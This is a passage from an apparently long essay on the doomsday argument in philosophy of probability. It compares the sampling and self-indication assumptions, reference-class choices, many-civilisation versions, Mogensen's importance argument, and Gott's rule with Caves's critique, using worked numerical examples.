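To find a reason, Bostrom considers what people would believe if they did not know their birth rank. He imagines a Mr Simpson, who draws a low-numbered ball in a case like Gott's two urns and insists that the two urns are still equally likely. An opponent can ask what chance Simpson would have given, before looking, to drawing that number from each urn. If he gives the ordinary answers, he is committed to favouring the urn with fewer balls.

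To win over a doomsday sceptic in this way, Bostrom needs a situation in which the sceptic knows everything relevant about wars and diseases but has no idea of his own birth rank. He does not find one, and his best attempt is a universe with a million intelligent species, where nobody knows their place among all observers. But the sceptic still knows that he is roughly the 60 billionth human, and he can refuse to assign equal probability to each rank within his own species. Bostrom admits that this problem is unresolved, and that people without the right intuitions may hold on to this objection.

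Adlam doubts that any such situation would settle the matter. She contrasts two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who wakes without a clock does not know the time, but a physical process made them wake when they did, and their beliefs should reflect what they know of that process. For the second kind, she uses the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a man who believes he is Dr Evil and receives a credible message that someone has created an exact duplicate of Dr Evil. He could know every physical fact about both bodies and still not know which one he was, because no process put him in one body rather than the other. Adlam concludes that he can rationally divide his belief between the two in any way that keeps his probabilities consistent.

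The sampling assumption is a rule of this kind, since it divides belief equally among all the people in each possible history. If equal division is optional, so is the shift in the estimate of extinction, because a person who gave their own rank the same probability in a long history as in a short one would not change their estimate. However, Adlam's strictest cases involve observers with identical experiences, and people born in different centuries have very different ones. Her argument applies to the birth-rank argument only if people set aside everything that tells them when they live, as supporters of the birth-rank argument ask them to do.

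### How self-indication cancels the shift

The best-known rival to the sampling assumption on its own comes from the philosopher Dennis Dieks. He held that people should take account of the fact that they exist at all before they consider their birth rank. According to the self-indication assumption, a history with a thousand times as many people gives a person a thousand times as many chances to exist. Each prior therefore gains a factor of *N*:

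$$P(N\mid \text{I exist})\propto N\,P(N)$$

The birth rank then brings in the factor of 1/*N*, as before, and for every total of at least *r*

$$P(N\mid \text{I exist},\,r)\propto \frac1N\times N\times P(N)=P(N)$$

The two factors cancel exactly. Suppose someone gives a prior of 5% to a total of 200 billion people and 95% to a total of 200 trillion, which is odds of 1 to 19. Taking their own existence into account changes the odds to 1 to 19,000, or about 0.005% for the smaller total. Learning that their rank is about 60 billion multiplies these odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1 to 19, or 5%. The sampling assumption alone would have raised the 5% to 98%. With self-indication, the estimate depends entirely on the evidence behind the prior, including evidence about threats.

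Olum's case for self-indication rests on a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone finds they are in one of the first ten rooms. By Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning, there is a 99% probability that the coin landed heads. Olum thinks the probability is 50%.

He compares this with two experiments on human subjects. In both, an experimenter with a very large pool of volunteers tosses a coin, then puts ten of them in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. In the first experiment, she picks them all at random. Anyone she picks should suspect tails, because tails would make them a hundred times as likely to be picked. If they then learn that their room number is low, heads and tails become equally likely again. In the second, she promises one volunteer a place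 in advance. That volunteer learns nothing about the coin from taking part, so a low room number should convince them that it landed heads.

Olum argues that coming into existence is like being picked at random, because everyone in the rooms can reason that way. At most ten people could have been guaranteed a place, so in the larger group the other 990 would have to reason from different information. This is a good argument against assuming a guaranteed place, but it doesn't explain what pool people are picked from, since possible people are not waiting anywhere to be picked. Sober objects that nothing assigns people to times, and the same objection applies to the idea that something selects which people will exist.

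*Antropocentric Bias* illustrates the intuition behind self-indication with an example that involves no observers. If someone has a green ball of unknown origin, it more likely came from whichever group contains more green balls. Few people would disagree, but both groups exist in this example, whereas self-indication applies the same reasoning to a choice between histories of which only one is real. Critics reject that extension.

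### The price of each assumption

Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment is the main objection to self-indication. Physicists have two remaining theories of the universe, which they consider about equally plausible. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are planning an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. Under self-indication, the philosopher's existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely.

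Olum replies that a theory may deserve a lower prior the more observers it implies. He compares it to a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. The stranger may be honest. If the promise rises to ten million dollars, people still keep their dollar, so they must find the larger promise much harder to believe. If belief in a theory likewise falls in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, the philosopher's advantage disappears and the physicists can run their experiment. (Olum is also willing to accept the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories really do start out equal.)

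This reply has weaknesses. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* considers a person whose expected number of observers is infinite. Self-indication would make that person certain that the true number exceeds any finite limit. People also have to limit the discount, because if they applied it to the number of future humans as well, their prior would fall in proportion to 1/*N* and the shift towards an early end would return. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that self-indication also leads people to expect a universe crowded with civilisations. This appears to conflict with the lack of any sign of them, although searches have covered only a small part of the possibilities.

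Brewer and colleagues keep the factor of 1/*N* for a similar reason. Their imaginary reasoner, Alice, uses all her evidence at once, including her birth rank. The probability of that evidence is the chance that anyone exactly like Alice exists, multiplied by the chance that she is the one "selected" from all the people who exist. Only one position in history has her rank, so a longer history does not make it more likely that she exists. The factor of 1/*N* comes from the selection step. The statistician Radford Neal leaves out this step, and without it the shift toward shorter histories disappears. Brewer and colleagues restore it because Alice could otherwise learn too much about astronomy from her own existence. If she started with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, she could spend her whole life in a jail cell and still conclude with 99.9% confidence that life arises on more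 than one in a thousand suitable planets.

Other writers find the sampling assumption harder to accept. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines the first two humans, who know that they will have billions of descendants if Eve conceives. A serpent assures them that she almost certainly won't, because it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to be the first two people out of billions. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*, 2024) argues that anyone who rejects self-indication has to agree with the serpent.

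The paper adds a more modern example, a bomb that will destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If a thousand times as many people will live without the explosion as with it, the sampling assumption alone raises the chance of a 47 from 2% to about 95%. Bostrom has defended such results by arguing that sound probabilistic reasoning will sometimes mislead people in unusual circumstances. The *Synthese* paper replies that the problem is that Adam and Eve have no good reason to be confident in the first place, not that they are misled.

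Each camp defends its assumption mostly by pointing to the other's worst case. This is a respectable way to argue in philosophy, but it makes the choice depend on which absurd conclusion a person finds harder to accept. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković say that a person can reject self-indication without accepting the doomsday argument, and that Olum's defence of self-indication fails.

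Leslie concedes that the doomsday argument can fail when the chances are known. He imagines that God has filled a small room with people and will fill a second room with ninety thousand times as many unless two dice land on double six. Someone in the small room who knows that the dice are fair, and that nothing has determined the result in advance, should keep the chance of double six at one in 36. Leslie thinks this only weakens the doomsday argument, because nobody knows the true chance that humanity will survive.

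*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* turns this concession into a calculation. Let *x* be the true chance that a species like ours ends after 200 billion births and not 200 trillion. Across many such species, the share of individuals born among the first 200 billion of their kind is 1/(1000 − 999*x*). A person who finds that they were born that early should multiply the prior for each value of *x* by this share, which favours the higher values. The result depends on how uncertain they were about *x*, even if their average estimate was one half in every case:

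| Prior belief about the true chance *x* | Posterior probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|
| Certainly one half | 50% |
| Probably near one half | 66% |
| Any value equally likely | 86% |
| Probably close to 0 or 1 | 97% |
| Certainly 0 or 1 | 99.9% |

The top row matches self-indication, and the bottom row matches the usual urn version. This compromise avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem because it lets the number of observers favour one chance outcome over another, but not one theory over another. It also gives evidence about threats more influence, since learning about weapons and diseases can reduce uncertainty about *x*. But it depends on a sharp distinction between chance outcomes and theories, and people who reject that distinction will reject the figures in the middle of the table.

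### Who counts as human

Dividing by *N* also requires deciding whom to count in the reference class, the group from which a person imagines being drawn. Olum shows the difficulty with a variation on the coin toss, in which God creates ten humans if the coin lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. A human in one of the first ten rooms should be almost certain of heads if chimpanzees belong to the reference class, and should give heads a probability of one half if they don't. The answer depends on whether the person could have been a chimpanzee, even though they know they are not one.

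Leslie thought people could choose the reference class to suit their question, and could even count remote descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human if those were the beings they cared about. Similarly, someone drawing balls of many shades from an urn can ask about the red ones or about everything from pink to purple, and each question has its own answer.

Bostrom's counterexample uses two reference classes, one containing all humans and the other only people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. He supposes that both groups will die out at the same time, and that ordinary evidence gives a 25% chance of this happening before 2100. The two classes then lead to different posterior probabilities for the same event.

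Invented round numbers show how far apart they can be. Suppose there will be 10 billion more births if humanity ends before 2100, and 940 billion more if it doesn't. Suppose also that 60 billion *Homo sapiens* have lived so far, that 5 billion of them have known about DNA, and that everyone born in future will know about it. Earlier species of the genus *Homo* account for another 100 billion past births.

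| Reference class | Total if the end comes before 2100 | Total otherwise | Posterior for an end before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members of *Homo* | 170 billion | 1,100 billion | 68% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 70 billion | 1,000 billion | 83% |
| People who know about DNA | 15 billion | 945 billion | 95% |

The prior is 25% in every row. New evidence about weapons or pathogens could change that prior, but it could not be used to choose between rows. Under the self-indication assumption, the number of people in the class cancels out and the probability returns to 25% in every row.

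Brewer and colleagues maintain that the problem is only apparent, provided the class is large enough for the question. In their example, the likelihood for the genus *Homo* is the likelihood for *Homo sapiens* multiplied by the proportion of the genus that belongs to our species, so they think both analyses draw on the same evidence. This works if that proportion is a separate unknown. But the other species of *Homo* are extinct, so the proportion rises with every human birth. It therefore depends on the total that Alice is trying to estimate, and the two classes produce different shifts, as the table shows. Brewer and colleagues describe their case as intuitive and leave the formal theory for later work.

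The choice of reference class also affects what the conclusion means. Bostrom notes that the total number of humans could stay small without extinction if our descendants change so much that they no longer belong to the class. The argument would then support an early transformation as much as an early extinction.

The birth-rank argument is valid in the sense that anyone who accepts a reference class, a prior, and the sampling assumption without self-indication must also accept the posterior. But a sound argument also needs true premises. The sampling assumption alone turns a 5% prior into 98%, while adding self-indication leaves it at 5%, and both assumptions are supposed to hold whatever the threats are. Someone who can't decide between them might take a weighted average. Even 10% confidence in the sampling assumption alone, with the rest going to self-indication, would raise the estimate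 from 5% to about 14%. But no data on weapons or diseases could show whether 10% was the right amount of confidence.

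## Versions that depend on facts about other civilisations or our own period

The birth-rank argument treats humanity as the only civilisation. If there are others, a person who reasons as if randomly drawn from all observers has to count their members too. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin worked out how this changes the result.

The argument begins with inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. In nearly all versions of the theory, the expansion is still continuing somewhere and the universe is infinite. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of histories in any finite region, so an infinite universe contains every possible history infinitely many times. Some civilisations at our stage will soon die out, while others will spread across their galaxies and last for millions of years.

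### What an early rank shows if there are many civilisations

Suppose that every short-lived civilisation produces 200 billion people and every long-lived one 200 trillion, and that half of all civilisations are long-lived. Every civilisation then has the same number of people with ranks in the first 200 billion, so half of all people with these early ranks belong to long-lived civilisations. Someone with an early rank should therefore give their own civilisation a one-half chance of lasting, the same as before they considered their rank, so there is no shift towards an early end.

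However, nobody knows what fraction of civilisations are long-lived, and an early rank is evidence about that. Let *f* be this fraction, and let *R* be the population of a long-lived civilisation divided by that of a short-lived one. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, derive the share of all people who have early ranks:

$$P(\text{early}\mid f)=\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}$$

In the example, *R* is 1,000, and the share equals the 1/(1000 − 999*x*) given earlier, with *x* = 1 − *f*. If half of all civilisations are long-lived, only about one person in 500 has an early rank. If one civilisation in a thousand is long-lived, about half of all people do. Someone who first thought these two fractions of long-lived civilisations equally likely should, on learning that their own rank is early, give the lower one a probability of 99.6%. Their estimate of humanity's chance of a long future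 falls from about 25% to about 0.3%.

In the universal doomsday argument, an early birth rank suggests that most civilisations are short-lived, but it is not evidence about humanity in particular. Humanity is probably like most civilisations, so it is probably short-lived too.

In *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, Gerig (2012) corrected a slip in Knobe and colleagues' version of the calculation. They had applied Bayes' theorem to the fraction itself, as if it were a person's degree of belief that their own civilisation would be short-lived. With half of all civilisations long-lived and *R* at 1,000, their formula would turn that half into one in a thousand, even for someone who knew the true fraction. Gerig instead applied the theorem to rival theories about the fraction, so someone who already knows the fraction has nothing to update. The 2013 paper, which Gerig wrote with two of the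 original three authors, follows this approach.

The self-indication assumption also cancels the universal argument, because it favours universes with more people, and a universe with more long-lived civilisations contains more people. Knobe and colleagues set the assumption aside as controversial. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin also leave it out, and say they disagree about it among themselves.

### Priors that give mild and severe results

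If every value of *f* is equally likely beforehand, humanity starts with an even chance of a long future. When *R* is one million, learning that our rank is early lowers that chance to about 7%, whereas the birth-rank argument would lower it to one in a million.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Gerig and colleagues also consider a person who thinks half of civilisations survive each threat but does not know how many threats there are. The table compares several priors when *R* is one billion, a ratio they consider quite possible.

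| Prior belief | Chance of a long future before considering rank | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra threat makes the total a quarter as probable | 86% | 67% |
| Every fraction of long-lived civilisations equally likely | 50% | 5% |
| Large numbers of threats very improbable (a bell curve) | about 40% | 2–3% |
| Five threats, with every survival rate equally likely for each | 3% | 0.003% |
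| Each extra threat makes the total three-quarters as probable | 40% | 0.0004% |
| All civilisations share the same fate | 50% | 0.0000001% |

The two priors that start at about 40% lead to very different conclusions. (The paper prints about 80% for both starting figures, but its formulas give about half that.) They differ mainly in the probability they give to a very large number of threats. Under the bell curve, that probability soon becomes negligible as the number rises, while under the other prior it falls more slowly than the chance of surviving that many threats. A person's views about unlikely but terrible possibilities can therefore decide the result. If *R* is large enough, even a one-in-a-million probability that only one civilisation in a billion grows large lowers humanity's chance to one in a thousand or less.

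The last row is the traditional argument again. If all civilisations must meet the same fate, counting the others makes no difference.

Gerig and colleagues write that confidence in a short or long future should rest on "our analysis of specific threats that we have considered", and on the possibility of threats nobody has noticed, as nuclear war was unimaginable before the 1930s. But they justify their own flat priors by ignorance and analyse no particular danger. Their 7% would be the same in a world without nuclear weapons, so the unchanged-estimate objection applies to that figure. The method itself avoids the objection, because someone who had studied the dangers and chosen a prior accordingly would get a different answer.

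The shift is large only for people who know little about how often civilisations survive, as in the earlier calculation with an uncertain chance of extinction. If someone has good reason to think that between 40% and 60% of civilisations survive, an early rank lowers their estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

### Threats that all civilisations share

Knobe and colleagues conclude that people should raise the probability they assign to threats common to all civilisations, but not to threats peculiar to Earth. An asteroid on course for the Earth is a local threat, because its orbit has no bearing on what happens around other stars. The total number of asteroids is a more general matter, because the process that formed our solar system probably left similar numbers in similar systems. If that process produces more asteroids than astronomers think, civilisations everywhere are in greater danger.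 An early rank makes this more probable, but has no effect on the probability that a particular asteroid is on course for the Earth.

Two imaginary dangers, each considered on its own, show how large the difference can be. In the first case, everyone knows that each civilisation has an independent 10% chance of dying in a collision, so nine in ten civilisations are long-lived and humanity's risk stays at 10% whatever anyone's birth rank. In the second, there is a 10% chance that some technology destroys every civilisation that discovers it, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. With *R* at 1,000, an early birth rank raises the risk from 10% to 99.1%. The birth-rank argument would raise the risk to 99.1% in both cases.

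So Knobe and colleagues advise people to worry more about undetected asteroids than about the orbit of each known one. They would also worry less about whether a particular nearby star will explode than about whether such explosions are deadlier to life than scientists believe.

Many dangers depend partly on facts common to all civilisations and partly on local ones. The physics that makes nuclear weapons possible is the same everywhere, but their use depends on the decisions of particular governments. The universal argument supports more pessimism about how civilisations in general cope with such weapons, but gives no extra reason to fear a particular government.

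Treating threats differently in this way is better than treating them all alike, but it raises the probability of a common threat because the threat is common, however weak the evidence for it. With *R* at one billion, the probability that some undiscovered technology destroys everyone rises from one in a million to 99.9%, if there are no other dangers. Gerig and colleagues note that the argument can multiply a probability by *R* at most, so suspicions below one in a billion would remain unimportant, but few people can judge whether a suspicion deserves a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion.

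### Evidence about other civilisations

Nobody has observed another civilisation, so the premise that there are many rests on cosmology. Gerig thinks that our existence and early rank also support it. He compares four possibilities: one small civilisation, one large one, a vast number of small ones, or a vast number of large ones. Starting with equal belief in each, he ends up almost certain that there are many small ones. He reasons that any given person is very unlikely to exist if there is only one civilisation. If there are many large ones, the person would almost certainly exist but would rarely have an early rank.

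Gerig's argument requires that the number of possible people is finite and that there are enough civilisations for nearly all of those people to exist. He accepts that it fails if actual people are always far fewer than possible ones. Brewer and colleagues draw a much weaker conclusion from the same starting point. In their model of a universe with many habitable sites, a person's existence supports only theories on which at least one observer was reasonably likely to arise somewhere, and gives no reason to prefer a theory with a million civilisations to a theory with one.

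An early rank also does not show why most civilisations are small. Olum argues in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that a civilisation that filled its galaxy might have a billion times as many members as ours. If even 10% of existing civilisations were like that, only about one person in a hundred million would live outside one. Our position would be ordinary only if fewer than about one civilisation in a billion grew so large. Olum finds it hard to believe that disasters stop all the rest.

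He considers several other explanations. Colonising a galaxy might be impossible for some unknown reason, or the universe might be finite and contain only a handful of civilisations. Advanced civilisations might consist of a single mind, or of beings too unlike us to belong in the reference class. Several obstacles could also combine. Nine of them, each passed by one civilisation in ten, would give the required one in a billion. Only some of these explanations involve extinction, so an early rank raises the combined probability of all the reasons for staying small, and it takes other evidence to decide how much of the increase belongs to extinction.

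Some observations could lower the universal argument's estimate. Finding several long-lived civilisations would suggest that the common dangers are survivable, but nobody can arrange to find them. Smaller pieces of evidence are easier to get. Astronomers can count asteroids now, and a low count would lower the estimated risk from a common danger as well as a local one. Learning how engineered diseases spread, or how reliably people can contain them, could do the same. This is ordinary research on threats, and it affects the estimate by changing the prior.

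In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) use a model based on the self-indication assumption to study *q*, the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand across many galaxies. Expanding civilisations fill space in which others could have arisen, so a low *q* leaves room for more civilisations like ours, and the self-indication assumption therefore favours it. Under this model, people who are extremely uncertain how often civilisations arise should divide their prior probability for each value of *q* by *q* itself. Someone who initially thinks 50% and 1% equally likely should then favour 1% by 50 to 1, and their estimate of humanity's chance of expanding falls from about 25% to about 2%. The same division applies separately to the chance of surviving each danger that all civilisations must survive on the way.

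In this model, searching the sky does not change the estimate of *q*. A search can show that expanding civilisations are rare, but not whether this is because few civilisations arise or because many arise and then fail to expand. Only humanity's own successful expansion would restore the original estimate, and by then the estimate would no longer be useful for judging the danger.

Olson and Ord offer an indirect test. Their model also implies that the maximum practical speed of expansion is probably low. Under the model, someone who initially thinks 10% and 90% of the speed of light are equally plausible should become 99.9% confident of the lower figure. If engineers find that much faster travel is practical, Olson and Ord would count this against the model and its prediction of extra risk. Work on fast spacecraft can begin to supply such evidence now. This evidence would test the model's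 assumptions about expansion and self-indication, but it would not show how dangerous any particular threat is.

### Importance instead of birth rank

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) starts from a different unlikely fact about people alive today. Mogensen thinks that, before looking at any evidence, a person should consider it very unlikely that they are among the most important people who will ever live. Yet if humanity survives the next few centuries and then lasts for a very long time, people alive now may be among them.

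His argument needs several empirical assumptions about the present period:

- The risk of extinction is unusually high, because humans have recently become able to destroy themselves.
- This period will end either in extinction or in a much longer era of very low risk, perhaps after people have spread to other planets.
- People alive now can knowingly change the chance of getting through it, for example by campaigning for nuclear disarmament.
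- Earlier people could not do so reliably, and later people will have much less at stake.

The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period "the time of perils", and the philosopher Derek Parfit called it "the hinge of history". Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected effect, for better or worse, that any action open to them would have on the total value of human history, compared with making no difference at all. A person who could have lowered the risk of extinction is therefore important even if they did nothing, or if humanity would have survived anyway.

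He supposes that 10 billion people live during the dangerous period and that nobody else is as important. He also supposes that 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon, and 100 trillion if it doesn't. The important people are then 10% of everyone in the first case and 0.01% in the second. Under the sampling assumption, someone who learns that they are one of the important people should multiply the odds of early extinction by 1,000, which raises a prior probability of 5% to 98.1%.

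The exact numbers matter little. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Harris points out that the result is the same whether the important group is 1 billion or 100 million, as long as it is the same size in both histories. Doubling the shorter history's total to 200 billion would lower the answer only to about 96%.

Unlike the birth-rank argument, this one depends on the existence of a danger that people can influence. Without threats, nobody could be important by preventing extinction, so the argument could not be made.

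### Whether importance is new evidence

Mogensen rejects the birth-rank argument but thinks his own survives. In his view, self-indication first favours the long history by a factor of 1,000. A person then notices that they are "here now", at a place and time that one person occupies whichever history is real. Under the sampling assumption, this favours the short history by the same factor, so the two cancel. Anyone at such a place and time was born before all the people who exist only in the long history. Their exact birth rank adds no further evidence, because each early rank has the same likelihood ratio, so the birth-rank argument would count the same evidence twice.

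We can know that we are living now without knowing how important we are. Mogensen concludes that our importance is further evidence, and that self-indication can't cancel it because the factor of 1,000 it provides has already been used up.

He considers the objection that people infer their importance from the fact that they live in this period. He replies that "I am here now" is less informative than "I live on Earth during the time of perils", and that even someone who knew the second might be powerless. He also asks why self-indication should cancel the evidence of location but not the evidence of importance. He answers that it could cancel either, but not both, and that people learn where they are before they learn how important they are. He sets aside Bostrom's complaint about reference classes, arguing that all reasoning from frequencies faces the same difficulty.

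By his own numbers, however, importance seems to add no evidence. Someone alive now already knows that they are among the first 100 billion people. That group includes all 10 billion important people in both the short history and the long one. The person's chance of being important is therefore 10% in both, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Evidence can be irrelevant in this way even if nobody could have deduced it. Suppose someone has drawn a ball from one of the two urns described earlier, one holding ten balls and the other a thousand, and knows only that its number is no higher than ten. They could not deduce from this that the number is even, but learning that it is would not help them identify the urn, because half of the first ten numbers are even in both.

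Someone who accepts the sampling assumption without self-indication would reach 98% by Mogensen's calculation, but they would already have reached 98% from their birth rank. The importance of our period could be separate evidence if early generations were more likely to have this much influence in histories that end soon. Showing that would require facts about technology and politics that the calculation leaves out.

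### The way out through powerlessness

Mogensen does not insist on the gloomy conclusion, and in the last part of *Doomsday rings twice* he looks for beliefs about humanity's place in history that would avoid it. One is that the present danger is not unusual because the risk will stay at 15% per century forever. This offers little comfort, since humanity would then have a better than even chance of dying out within 450 years and a 99% chance within 3,000.

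Another possibility is that the risk will fall and then rise again in the distant future, when the stars burn out. The average person might then face about as much danger as people do today. But fewer lives would remain to be saved by then, so people alive now would still be far more important than most.

The third possibility is that people today have almost no influence over whether humanity survives. Mogensen compares them to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid approach. If they have so little influence, they are not especially important, and the argument gives them no reason to raise their estimate. He leans towards this answer but isn't sure of it, or whether reducing extinction risk would then still deserve a high priority.

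Evidence that people can deflect asteroids or contain a pandemic would ordinarily lower an estimate of extinction risk. In Mogensen's argument, it also supports the premise that people alive now are unusually important, which raises the estimate, while evidence that nothing they do makes any difference would lower it.

Nobody can gather such evidence with the necessary precision. Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives. Even an influence that small would make a person very important. Historians can study whether campaigns against nuclear weapons changed what governments did, but no study could rule out a change in extinction risk of one in a hundred million. If humanity survives the dangerous period, that will show that the prediction of early extinction was wrong, but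 the evidence is centuries away.

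## Gott's rule and the lifetimes it assumes

Gott's rule requires no premise about other civilisations or the importance of people alive today. Its derivation takes only a few lines, and critics have mostly attacked the inference from that derivation to a forecast.

### From a random moment to a range of years

Let *t* be a thing's age when someone observes it, and *T* its total lifetime, which nobody yet knows. If the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime, the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. There is then a one-quarter chance that no more than a quarter of the lifetime has passed, in which case the future will be at least three times as long as the past. In general, the future is at least *Y* times as long as the past whenever the fraction is 1/(1+*Y*) or less, so

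$$P(T-t\ge Yt)=\frac{1}{1+Y}$$

The future has a 39/40 chance of being at least 1/39 as long as the past, and a 1/40 chance of being at least 39 times as long. The chance that it falls between these limits is therefore 38/40, or 95%, which gives Gott's 95% range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years for humanity.

The next century is 1/2,000 of humanity's age so far. With that value of *Y*, the formula gives the risk of about 0.05%.

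### Years or births

Anyone using the rule can measure humanity's age in births instead of years, as Bostrom did. Recent estimates put the number of people born so far at about 117 billion, with about 130 million more births each year. At that pace, the next century will add 13 billion births, and the rule gives a chance of 13/(117 + 13), or 10%, that humanity will end within that century.

| | Counting years | Counting births |
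|---|---|---|
| Humanity's age | 200,000 years | 117 billion births |
| Even chance of ending within | 200,000 years | 900 years |
| 95% range for the time left | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 23 to 35,000 years |
| Risk in the next century | 0.05% | 10% |

Using the older count of 60 billion past births would raise the 10% to about 18%, and halving the birth rate would lower it to about 5%.

The two forecasts nearly contradict each other. Gott's rule gives humanity a 97.5% chance of lasting another 5,100 years when applied to years, but only about a 15% chance when applied to births. Both forecasts assume that people alive today have an ordinary place in human history, but their place can't be ordinary in both years and births. If humanity lasts another 200,000 years with births at the present rate, today's people live at the midpoint of its history in years but are among the first 0.5% of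 all births. If it ends after another 117 billion births, they are at the midpoint in births but live in the last 0.5% of the years.

In assuming a random moment, Gott applies the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should consider them equally likely. Its well-known defect is that the answer depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, draws on the philosopher John Norton to explain why spreading belief evenly is not the same as ignorance. Anyone who spreads their belief evenly over a range must think the answer is three times as likely to lie in a given third of the range as in a given ninth, which is already a definite opinion.

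Steven Goodman objected to Gott's reliance on this principle in a letter to *Nature* in 1994. The economist John Quiggin made the same complaint in a comment on the philosopher Brian Weatherson's blog post *Against the Copernicans* (2007). Another commenter answered that people sometimes have positive grounds for treating an observation as random. For example, someone can know they drew a raffle ticket at random without knowing how many tickets there were. Quiggin accepted that such cases exist, but thought the problem was identifying them.

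In his reply in *Nature*, Gott presented the rule as following from Bayes' theorem, with a standard prior for a positive quantity of unknown size. With that prior, the forecast is the same whether time is measured in days or years. He also applied the rule to a person's rank in a sequence. But births are not a unit of time, because the number of births per year has grown enormously, and Gott gave no reason in the reply to prefer counting years or counting births.

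Gott has also argued that the right answer must be the one that a poll of all observers would confirm. Applied to human history, this test favours counting births over counting years, and so puts the risk for this century at 10% rather than 0.05%. Exactly one in ten of all humans belong to the last tenth of births, but many more than one in ten may live in the last tenth of the years. By Leslie's estimate, about a tenth of all the people who had ever lived were alive when he wrote, although a human lifetime is less than 1/2,000 of the species' past. If humanity ended soon, a forecast based on years would therefore have failed for far more people than its stated odds allow.

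### What happens when the age is known

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, identifies a problem that remains whichever count people use. It can be seen in a town where four shops open every year, three of which last exactly 10 years and one exactly 100. At any time, the town has 30 short-lived shops and 100 long-lived ones, and half of each kind are in the first half of their lives. A visitor who walks into a shop at random, without learning when it opened, has an even chance of picking one that will last at least as long as it already has. Gott's rule is correct here, and would be for any other mixture of lifetimes, provided that shops opened at a steady rate.

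Then the shopkeeper tells the visitor how old the shop is.

| Age of the shop | Number of such shops | Chance of lasting at least as long again |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 20 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 years | 20 | 25% |
| 10 to 50 years | 40 | 100% |
| 50 to 100 years | 50 | 0% |
| All shops | 130 | 50% |

The rule's 50% is correct across all the shops in the town, but it is wrong within every age group. To predict how much longer a shop of known age will last, the visitor needs to know how long shops in this town last.

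Caves proves this in general. Let Π(*t*) be the probability that a thing lasts at least as long as *t*, which a person works out from their prior for lifetimes. If the thing is in progress and its age is unknown, the chance that its future will be at least *Y* times its past is 1/(1+*Y*), whatever the prior. Once the age is known, the chance becomes

$$P(T-t\ge Yt\mid t)=\frac{\Pi\big((1+Y)t\big)}{\Pi(t)}$$

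This formula depends only on the prior for lifetimes and the age, so the random moment of observation no longer matters. Learning the age rules out every lifetime shorter than *t* and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

This is why Caves calls the rule's independence from the prior "a dead give-away that it has no predictive power". Half of all shops are in the first half of their lives whether a town's shops last a decade or a thousand years, so knowing this can't help anyone work out which kind of town they are in, or how long an eight-year-old shop will survive. In Caves's view, Gott's reasoning at the Berlin Wall would have been faultless if he had not known when the Wall went up. But Gott knew it was eight years old, so he should have based his forecast on what he already believed about how long such walls last.

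An earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), tests the rule on cases where the lifetimes are known. In one, a prisoner wakes in a room where terrorists have set a timer to release poison gas after 30 minutes, and sees that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's rule gives an even chance of at least 20 more minutes before the gas is released, but exactly 10 remain. In another, an atom has been in an excited state for 15 minutes, and atoms of its kind stay in that state for 20 minutes on average. The rule gives it a 20% chance of staying excited for another hour, but the true chance is 5%, however long the atom has already been excited.

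### How threats enter the forecast

Caves's analysis makes the unchanged-estimate objection exact. He describes a thing's prospects by its death rate, λ, which is the chance per year that it will end, given that it has lasted so far. The chance of surviving another *s* years depends only on the death rates during those years:

$$P(\text{lasting another } s \text{ years})=\exp\left(-\int_t^{t+s}\lambda(u)\,du\right)$$

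A new weapon raises humanity's yearly risk of extinction from the date of its invention, and a defence against asteroids lowers it. Gott's rule is equivalent to setting that risk at one divided by the species' age in years. This gives a species 200,000 years old a risk of 1 in 200,000 per year, whatever dangers it faces. A world with a 20% risk of extinction per century has a yearly risk about 450 times as high, and a world with a 0.1% risk per century has one about twice as high. Two worlds of the same age but with different dangers have different chances of surviving the century, so Gott's rule, which gives both the same forecast, must be wrong about at least one.

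Someone who can't tell which world they are in might still have a prior that leads to Gott's rule. Caves has shown only that this prior doesn't follow from observing at a random moment.

### Two priors that lead to the rule

In another letter to *Nature* in 1994, a critic named Buch found a prior that produces Gott's forecasts, and Gott adopted the derivation. It starts by making each lifetime *T* probable in proportion to 1/*T*. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended this prior for positive quantities of unknown size. It makes a lifetime between 1 and 10 years exactly as probable as one between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If the observer arrives at a random moment in the lifetime, the likelihood of finding any particular age is also proportional to 1/*T*. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/*T*², and

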